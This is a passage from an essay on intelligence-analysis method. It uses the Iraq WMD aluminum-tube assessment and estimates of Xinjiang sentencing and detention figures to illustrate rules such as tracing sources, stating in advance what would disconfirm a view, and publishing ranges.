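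Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of orders for rocket tubes would match the declared rocket, but only 10% of orders for centrifuge tubes would. An analyst who began at 4 to 1 odds in favour of centrifuges should have moved to 4 to 9 after seeing a match, which is about a 31% probability of centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq. Intelligence agencies had badly underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years. But the Commission criticised analysts for letting the suspicion harden until they wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons of mass destruction, and read contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. Even a perfect source might not have settled the matter, because only a handful of Saddam's advisers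 knew of some of his decisions to stop weapons work.

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. This finding relied partly on the analysts' own statements, and analysts may not notice or admit that they know which answer is welcome. But bad methods explain most of the failure even without pressure, and other countries' intelligence services had also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

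### Working rules

An analyst should trace each claim to the person, document or photograph it started from, and count origins instead of reports. Sometimes arithmetic reveals an unacknowledged common origin. For example, shahit.biz compares a court report's figure of 15,830 people sentenced in Xinjiang in 2013 with a yearbook's figure of 16,438 people whose sentences took effect that year. The difference is exactly the 608 people recorded in the yearbook as spared punishment by the courts. Both figures are probably too low, since the court report's own totals for different crimes add up to at least 19,124.

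A majority is a poor way to settle a disagreement, because the sources that agree may share an error. For 2017, shahit.biz accepted three sources that implied at least 127,861 sentences and rejected two lower figures, partly because more sources supported the higher range. All three relied on counts of court cases, so an error in those counts could have affected them all. The project's other reason was much better, because its records of individual victims also supported the higher range and did not depend on case counts.

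When a source proves false, everyone who used it has to hear about it. That is possible only if they recorded where each claim came from.

Before looking at new evidence, an analyst should write down what would count against her view. Those who believed Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges could have agreed beforehand that an exact match with a known rocket would lower their confidence. They would then have found it much harder to explain the match away. Someone who believed that China was detaining a million people could have said that a detention rate of 2% in a Uyghur county would change her mind. The police files could have shown such a rate, so the 12% they did show supports her view.

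She should also make sure that two figures measure the same thing before comparing or averaging them. The average of 1.1 million people in camps and the Defense Department's three million is about two million, but it doesn't measure the size of any actual group, because the Defense Department's figure probably includes people who went home every night.

Finally, she should publish a range, together with the assumption that affects it most. For the number of people held in all kinds of custody in Xinjiang in 2018, that assumption is the detention rate outside the Uyghur south. If the rate there was the same as in Konasheher, the total is about 1.3 million, and if it was a quarter of Konasheher's, the total is about 900,000. A reader who learns more about the north can then correct the estimate without starting again. American policymakers could not do this in 2002, because the intelligence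 agencies did not tell them how little evidence supported the main judgements on Iraq.
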